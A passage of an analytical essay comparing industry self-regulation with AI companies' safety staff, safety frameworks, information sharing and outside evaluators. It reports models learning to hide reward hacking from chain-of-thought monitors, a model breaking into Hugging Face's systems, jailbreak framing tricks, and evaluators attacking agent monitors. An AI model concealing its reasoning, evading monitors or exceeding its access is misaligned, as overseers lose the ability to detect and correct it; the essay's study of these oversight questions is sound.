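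The detailed figures are also inconsistent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked separately at accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or a breach of safety rules related to the codes. They estimated that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 of these a year per 100 plants, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. At least one estimate must be wrong, because the total should include the 6.70. The results are also only weakly significant.

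A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30% of the raw rate for members. This estimate is more believable, although matching can account only for recorded differences between plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but probably far fewer than 69% of them.

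Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that peers contributed to this. Chief executives from leading firms pressed their less compliant counterparts at quarterly regional meetings. Each chief executive also had to sign the company's annual report, and plants had to audit their own safety. This could have made senior managers focus more on safety. But the data show only which companies were members, so the study can't separate the effects of the meetings from those of the audits. The meetings were also between chief executives, not safety managers.

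If both results are right, cost probably explains the difference. Checking pressure valves more often is fairly cheap and protects the company from lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and the workers have every reason to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases can mean redesigning a production process, and several of the chemicals were not regulated, so a company might spend a lot and get little back. On this account, the programme moved firms towards measures already in their interest.

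### What changed the programme

Membership also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others, and that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Investors and the public may have had good reason to be reassured about accidents, if these did become rarer, but they had much less reason to be reassured about pollution.

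King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this needs sanctions, administered by informed outsiders. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's institute, which was backed by a federal regulator. The two industries differ in many other ways, including the number of companies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the plant-level data. King later gave a broader list in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties who check compliance. It also cites a federal report to credit King's own research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

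The programme began requiring independent certification of every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. All the pollution and accident estimates above come from earlier years, when companies assessed their own compliance. They are therefore a poor guide to the programme today, though a fair one to what membership achieves without outside checks.

### When a promise to self-police means something

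Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through on this commitment if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so, which fits the finding that Responsible Care did least for the firms that were furthest behind.

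Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. This doesn't necessarily contradict King and Lenox. A plant manager who signs up to escape a fine gets what he wants as soon as he signs, whereas one who expects regular inspections has a reason to keep his promise. But regulators don't choose plants to inspect at random, so some of the apparent effect of inspections may come from the kinds of plants they choose.

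On this evidence, inspection helps most, and sanctions matter as a possible consequence of a bad inspection. Threatening firms seems to do little if it only gets them to sign.

### The ethics and compliance officer's post

Firms can appoint a compliance officer in name only, just as they can adopt a code in name only. Chandler (2014), in *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity*, studied what led companies to create the post of ethics and compliance officer and what led them to put it into effect. The key distinction is between critical events that affect many firms, such as a national scandal, and those that affect a single firm.

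Chandler's research on the years 1990 to 2008 found that companies created the post of compliance officer in response to pressures on business as a whole, but that the money and staff they gave it depended on factors specific to the firm. A bank might appoint an officer because every large company seemed to be doing so after a wave of scandals elsewhere. That officer could have a title and a hotline but no budget. A bank that had just had its own scandal would be more likely to give the officer a department.

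Firms that committed more resources to the post benefited more from it, but a benefit to the firm doesn't necessarily mean less harm to customers or employees. Firms also didn't choose their budgets at random, and one that can afford a well-staffed ethics office may be doing well for other reasons.

Chandler (2015) acknowledges in *Why Institutions Matter* that the project would not have been possible without the support of the Ethics & Compliance Officers Association, a membership body for the profession. The association is much closer to an informal peer network than a chemical trade body is, because its members are the officers themselves. But contact between officers plays a limited part in the findings. A colleague at another company can explain how to set up the post and help an officer argue for it, while the size of the budget seems to depend mostly on what has happened at the officer's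 own firm.

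## Safety staff at AI companies

Few people who work on safety at AI companies would call themselves compliance officers. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system do what its developers intend, and how to notice when it doesn't. Evaluation teams test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Policy staff decide what customers may use the models for and help write the safety frameworks that companies publish. Responsible-AI staff work with product teams on problems such as bias and privacy, so their job is closest to a privacy officer's.

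Like compliance officers, safety staff depend on colleagues with other goals. An evaluation team that finds a problem a week before a launch has to persuade somebody senior to delay it. But many safety staff are also researchers, who can test their concerns and share the results. A bank officer who reports a customer will probably never learn whether the suspicion was correct. An alignment researcher who suspects that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes can train one model with it and one without, then publish the comparison. A researcher at a rival company can then repeat the experiment.

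The White House is pushing the companies towards something more like ordinary compliance. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each should have an outside auditor and an internal team to monitor model safety. By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for its technical controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

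The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team, much as many of the firms Chandler studied created ethics officer posts with little funding.

### What studies of responsible-AI staff have found

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. They found that staff had become more aware of responsible AI, that work on it had become more professional and routine, and that companies were using more toolkits, guidelines and policies. But staff still often lacked training and support from their employers, and the toolkits were often too general for a particular product or stage of development.

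The review is better evidence that companies adopted these measures than that the work changed. Of the studies it covers, 106 used interviews, only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while they do their jobs, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues want more researchers to spend long periods inside companies, and want regulators to care more about real accountability than about procedure.

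Their main findings cover outside contact with users, subject experts and the people who label training data, but not with counterparts at other companies. Evidence for those ties has to come from other sources.

### Ties that outsiders can see

Safety researchers leave more public traces than bank compliance officers do, because they announce new jobs and put their names on papers and letters. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind, then helped lead that work at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Someone with that history knows how three rival companies approached the same problems and whom to ask at each.

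Staff movement between companies may be lopsided, however. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the summer of 2026, writes that not many people leave the company. If so, Anthropic probably learns more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals learn from Anthropic's.

Joint papers are fairly good evidence of contact, since writing one takes weeks or months of messages. On a paper with dozens of authors, though, some may only have commented on a draft. Open letters are weaker evidence, because two people can sign the same letter without having met.

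Letters show which views staff at different companies share. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, they asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. At a bank, a compliance officer would normally run such a channel. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Senior colleagues who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Few compliance officers would expect to keep their jobs after criticising an employer this openly.

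Researchers could roughly map this community from author lists, job histories and signatures. The map would exaggerate the importance of people who publish, because an evaluator who writes only internal reports would hardly appear on it. It would also show who has worked together, but not who phones whom for advice.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. In August both published the results under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

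OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects.

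Few contacts between organisations in other professions left such a clear record. Each company received a list of its model's faults from people who did the same job elsewhere and had no stake in the model's success. Nurses in Michigan could compare infection rates, but staff from rival units did not test their catheters.

What happened next is much less clear. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, had improved on several of the weaknesses. But most of the work on GPT-5 must have been done before the exercise, so Anthropic's findings can't explain much of the improvement. Evaluators also know their own company's models best, and a test designed for one model may be unfair to another.

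### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a more permanent arrangement. The Forum is an industry body for AI safety whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March of that year they signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

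An evaluator at one company might find that a model will explain how to make a poison if the request looks like an exam question. The same trick may well work on a competitor's model, and a warning would let the competitor start on a fix that afternoon, much as a call between two bank officers can change their work at once. Unlike the bank officers, the evaluator would have a written agreement covering the exchange, as pilots and airlines do when they share safety data.

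According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), sharing vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols has helped members make their models safer. The Forum has also used their information-sharing agreement to write guidance on prompts about biology or computer security that could serve good or bad purposes, and it plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum. But the update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members sent or whether anyone fixed a model because of one.

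The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) described the field as still in the early stages of building such mechanisms. It warned against treating the three activities in its title as the same thing, because a system designed for all three may be too broad for anyone to act on.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, offer an outside check, but only on what companies disclose. For 16 companies that had signed an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, most of them in 2023, they turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

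Four of the questions Wang and colleagues asked were about information sharing: whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared it with governments, whether it had a forum or other mechanism for sharing, and whether that forum covered risks. A company probably earns some of these points just by belonging to a forum.

The Forum's six members had the six highest overall scores, each at least 60%, but membership may not be the reason. The same six were among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, so they may have been the ones that took the commitments most seriously or faced the most attention. The research also ends before the March 2025 agreement.

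Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence of it, and may have no right to reveal what it has shared with others. Two companies that swapped jailbreaks in confidence every week could therefore score nothing for doing so. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

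### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

Safety staff at several companies share a norm about the reasoning that many AI models write before they answer. A model with a programming task may write several pages of it, which staff or another AI system can read. If the reasoning includes a plan to fake the test results, they can raise an alarm.

Companies train these models partly by trial and error, using automatic graders that reward good results. The norm is that graders should not reward or punish what the notes contain. If a grader penalises any mention of cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

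When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it wrote that it could not train the notes the model writes as it reasons to follow company policies or please users if it wanted to use them for monitoring. It hid the raw notes from users and showed them a summary, partly for this reason and partly to protect its competitive advantage. In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested the effect of such training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model heavily for writing in its notes about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

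Four months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made a similar case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper had about 40 authors, including Baker and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They argued that readable reasoning gives companies a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour, and that training the notes directly could destroy it. They asked companies to measure how well monitors could read a model's reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release the model, but they did not demand a ban.

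The evidence here doesn't settle the first of the three questions, whether contact led to adoption. OpenAI had the rule before the joint paper, so the paper can't explain why OpenAI adopted it. Google researchers co-wrote the paper, which makes peer influence plausible there, but they could also have read OpenAI's published experiment and reached the same conclusion independently. The paper may have recorded an agreement that already existed.

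An accident at Google is the best evidence on whether the norm changed the work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

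Google's account suggests that the norm was company policy but that a policy was not enough. Compliance depends on exactly which text the graders receive, and a programmer can get that wrong without noticing. Google found and published its mistake, whereas a company that never checked would have nothing to report and would look more careful than Google.

It is even harder to tell whether the norm has reduced harm. It preserves a way of catching misbehaviour, but this helps only if models write down their reasoning and someone reads it and acts on it. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing down their thinking closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. Written reasoning could therefore become less useful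 even at a company that follows the norm perfectly.

### What rivals keep to themselves

French and Belgian bank officers trusted each other partly because they did not feel like competitors. Such trust is harder for safety staff at AI companies, because what they know about a model's risks is often what a competitor would most like to know.

Zarkesh gives the example of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The rate at which a company's loss is falling helps predict how powerful its next models will be, so knowing it would help anyone trying to agree on a safe pace of development. It is also among the industry's most closely guarded information. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but adds that OpenAI may expect an agreement based on this measure to suit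 its own competitive position.

The letter is mainly about distrust. Anthropic's case for building powerful models rests largely on the belief that others would build them less safely. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company and its staff a reason to think badly of competitors, since a kinder view would make their own work harder to justify. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and came to think better of OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh now calls that earlier view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "far too cynical". Zarkesh adds in the letter that Anthropic can hardly lead other companies by example if it has alienated them.

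This is one person's account, and Zarkesh worked on training methods and research infrastructure, not on a safety team. Zarkesh had also already lost confidence in Anthropic, and so may have been more inclined to like its rivals. But the conversations that changed Zarkesh's mind mostly came after the job ended. If that is typical, staff who stay may know their counterparts mainly through papers and the news.

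Zarkesh also points out that outside evaluators can't remove the need for trust. Any deal to slow down would leave room for judgement, and each company would have to believe that the others were trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

### The fear of antitrust law

Competition law gives the companies another reason to limit contact with one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may stop companies from cooperating on safety, even when it would be lawful. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what the law allowed. That year, US authorities withdrew their long-standing general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

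The antitrust risk depends on how the companies cooperate. Exchanging jailbreaks between evaluation teams doesn't reduce what customers can buy, but an agreement to stop training new models for six months might, and restricting output is a classic antitrust offence. Felstead lists a joint pause among the possible forms of cooperation, along with joint testing, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and pooling computing power for safety work. Felstead wants Congress to consider protections modelled on those that already exist for joint research and information sharing, or at least wants regulators to issue clearer guidance.

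In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

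The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because competitors who separately reach the same decision don't normally break the law. But a company's lawyers may tell researchers to stop calling their counterparts long before any court rules. Some of this caution may be excessive, as personnel writers' alarm about wrongful dismissal suits was. A company that would rather not share information can also cite antitrust risk as a respectable excuse. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, however, have exchanged jailbreaks under an agreement designed to comply with antitrust law, so some sharing is evidently possible.

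### The planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's own regulator.

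The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, but nobody had set out what the body could do to a company that ignored its standards.

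The comparison with FINRA is weaker if the government isn't involved. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to the SEC. A body that AI companies can leave and no regulator oversees would look more like Responsible Care in its early years, when nobody outside checked members' work. Government oversight might also have made it easier to defend the body against antitrust complaints.

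Still, common standards for incident reports could spread information that the existing ties can't. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may remember a near miss but have no right to describe it, and a joint paper covers only what every author's employer is willing to publish. Regular reports could also reach people who have no friends at the other company. However, the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the new body can certify any.

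## Frontier safety frameworks at AI companies

The planned standards body does not exist yet, but some AI companies already publish frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous AI capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. About two years later, twelve companies had one, and California and the European Union had written such documents into their rules. The spread of these frameworks is easier to trace than that of grievance procedures because Anthropic thanked in print the people it borrowed from.

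### Who wrote the form

In 2023 ARC Evals, a small nonprofit now called METR, was advising on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a company should state in a good policy: which test results would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, which protections it needs, how it will look for warning signs, whether it will pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

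If tests showed that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, such a policy would require the company to have safeguards that reliably stop the model from helping, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying it. The company could not release the model, even to its own staff, until it had the safeguards, and it would have to stop building models with that ability if it lacked the security.

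Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the same month. It thanked ARC Evals for leading the work that "inspired our approach", and in the policy itself it credited emerging government proposals and Paul Christiano, a researcher who was developing the idea with ARC Evals. Anthropic added a ladder of safety levels modelled on American rules for handling dangerous germs. It placed its then-current models at level 2 and accepted that it would have to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up.

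This is more direct evidence that contact led to adoption than the studies of personnel managers offer. But ARC Evals was an outside evaluator, so it acted more like a consultant who carries material between clients than a peer at a rival company.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both kept the core idea of setting capability thresholds in advance and tying safeguards to them. It is less clear how the idea reached them. ARC Evals had consulted several organisations, but staff at either company could have read Anthropic's policy online. Both companies also faced similar pressure from the White House commitments, which eight more firms signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence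 Companies* (2023).

An international agreement then spread safety frameworks to companies with no obvious link to ARC Evals. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea were among those that did. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, helped G42 write its framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

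People also moved between organizations. Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals with the wording, joined Anthropic in 2025. ARC Evals had expected something like this in 2023, writing that regulators would be able to hire people who had put the policies into practice.

The copied frameworks differ. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA and Cohere pay more attention to risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

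### The clause about competitors

ARC Evals worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested that a company could continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk, but only after trying everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would also have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

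Several companies' safety frameworks take other developers' safeguards or models into account. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote Anthropic's statement that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Meta and Google DeepMind built the comparison into their thresholds. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, and Google DeepMind compares its models with those already widely available.

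If one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum responds that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Nobody has shown that the companies took the clause allowing such changes from ARC Evals, and any business with aggressive rivals might have thought of it independently.

### From voluntary document to legal duty

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly what counts as one. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office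 a framework that meets listed criteria. METR, which designed this kind of framework, provides technical assistance to that office.

According to the newsletter post *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, New York's law drew on a text that Axios described as "nearly verbatim" to California's SB 53, though the final version has penalties of up to $3 million. The post criticizes both states for dropping duties to make models safe while keeping duties to disclose. This is one commentator's reading, but it fits what Stelling and colleagues report about SB 53.

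Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity fits California fairly well, because a company there writes the promises that the state can punish it for breaking. A company that promises little therefore risks little punishment. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its existing policy. A company with two documents may hope that the state will enforce only the more modest one. The theory fits the EU less well, because the EU's code lists what a framework must contain.

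The order of events also counts against the theory. Personnel managers designed their procedures to cope with an existing law, whereas ARC Evals had no law to comply with and was trying to prevent a catastrophe. It wrote that it had designed the policies as a first step for companies, not for policymakers, and did not want them to replace regulation. It hoped that regulators would learn from them, which would not be a failure of law if the ideas were good, and it expected outsiders to demand more than companies had demanded of themselves.

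A problem arises if the legislature adopts the idea after companies have weakened it. Soon after Anthropic published its policy, the commentator Oliver Habryka complained that people were confusing it with the ideal policy ARC Evals had in mind (quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*). Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the public never authorised private companies to write such rules, an objection that would apply even to an excellent policy.

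### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the researchers expected low marks.

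| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that combined the twelve companies' best provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%. The companies had thus copied the form of a safety framework much more readily than one another's strongest promises. The gap was widest in governance, where banks and nuclear plants have offered models for decades. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

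Marks for risk culture were especially low, with eight companies at 10% or below. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it described safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Eight companies also scored 10% or below on encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic and G42 got 90% for letting employees report breaches anonymously.

The scores are based only on what the documents say, so a company could lose marks for leaving out safety drills it runs every month, or gain marks for promising drills it never holds. SaferAI, which designed the standard, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Meta's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. Even without favouritism, though, a framework written with help from the standard's designer would probably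 score well.

### Revisions in both directions

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft it committed itself to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it "may" give them access to certain documents. The draft also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI later removed. Its model Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

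The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, became vaguer in several places. One threshold had covered AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace, but it now refers only to "historical rates". The new version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company cite competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. But it added large-scale manipulation of people by AI to the dangers the company tests for.

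Anthropic's change was the most important. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May still described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained its reasons at length. The same month it produced a report on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed part of it. Anthropic had given up a promise that would have required a large sacrifice, but it gave outsiders more to examine.

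A company may weaken its written framework while improving its practice, or because it has learned that the original threshold made no sense. Outsiders can rarely tell why a framework changed, because few companies publish a list of changes with reasons. The timing of xAI's revision is not reassuring, though.

### Whether the work changed

The release of Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence for the frameworks. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was releasing the model with its level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had written the rule before it had the model, and following it took money and effort. The company might have made the same choice without a framework, but the framework at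 least gave its safety staff a written rule to cite.

Evidence on delays is weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026. The next day Sam Altman said pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Neither fact shows that OpenAI halted the rollout because of its framework. By then the company was also under heavy public pressure, after one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

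That break-in is the best evidence against the frameworks. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and nobody had acted on them. Executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score of the twelve. A class-action lawsuit over the break-in cites California's frontier AI law to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the model acted on its own. The case may give judges an early chance to decide how much weight to give a company's safety paperwork.

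### What developers thought of the documents

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked eight people, including engineers, what they thought of documentation. All eight worked at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related jobs. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, they placed 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act on a chart of effort against impact.

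Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management were all in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled the "Money Pit". The developers thought documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance. They were much keener on automatic logging of what the system did. They already wanted it because customers' error reports were often incomplete, and they soon installed a tool for it. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI was an easy win because the product already did so.

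The workshop's participants were eight people at one small firm, and one of the researchers was the firm's AI governance officer. The firm makes training software for industry, and the requirements come from the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, not from the code for the most powerful models. The workshop therefore provides little direct evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

The result is still plausible, but the developers were judging whether a document helped them or their users, and some documents exist so that outsiders can check the developers' work. Suppose a company records why it judged a model safe to release. The engineer who built the model learns nothing from the record and rates it useless, but an auditor could use it to discover that the company had skipped a test.

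### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checks used to be mostly about procedure. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its own process. A reviewer could confirm that the company had filed a safety report without assessing whether the report was correct.

In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work. This tests practice directly, much as INPO's inspectors watch operators in a simulator instead of reading the manual. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

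That autumn the arrangement became more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

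An evaluator working inside a company can notice things that no document would record, such as a test that staff ran after the decision it was meant to inform. Unlike bank examiners, though, these evaluators are there by agreement, so the company can send them away. METR also depends on companies for free access to their models, and it helped invent the frameworks, so it has some reason to want them to look worthwhile. The vulnerabilities it reported at Anthropic suggest that these ties have not made it timid.

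### The auditors promised to the White House

The accord of September 2026 would also extend outside checks to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber and colleagues report that some signatories were already following parts of it. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", so lawmakers could again model a law on what the companies have agreed to.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents.

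Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still good because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop for a lenient one.

By the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, the companies are also due to announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

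The accord has so far produced a timetable but no audits yet. METR's published reviews, which mostly concern Anthropic, are the most substantial outside check to date. An auditor starting in January could begin by comparing dates. If a company promised to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, its records should show when the results reached the people who approved the launch. At OpenAI, the auditor could also ask what happened to the warnings staff sent before the Hugging Face break-in.
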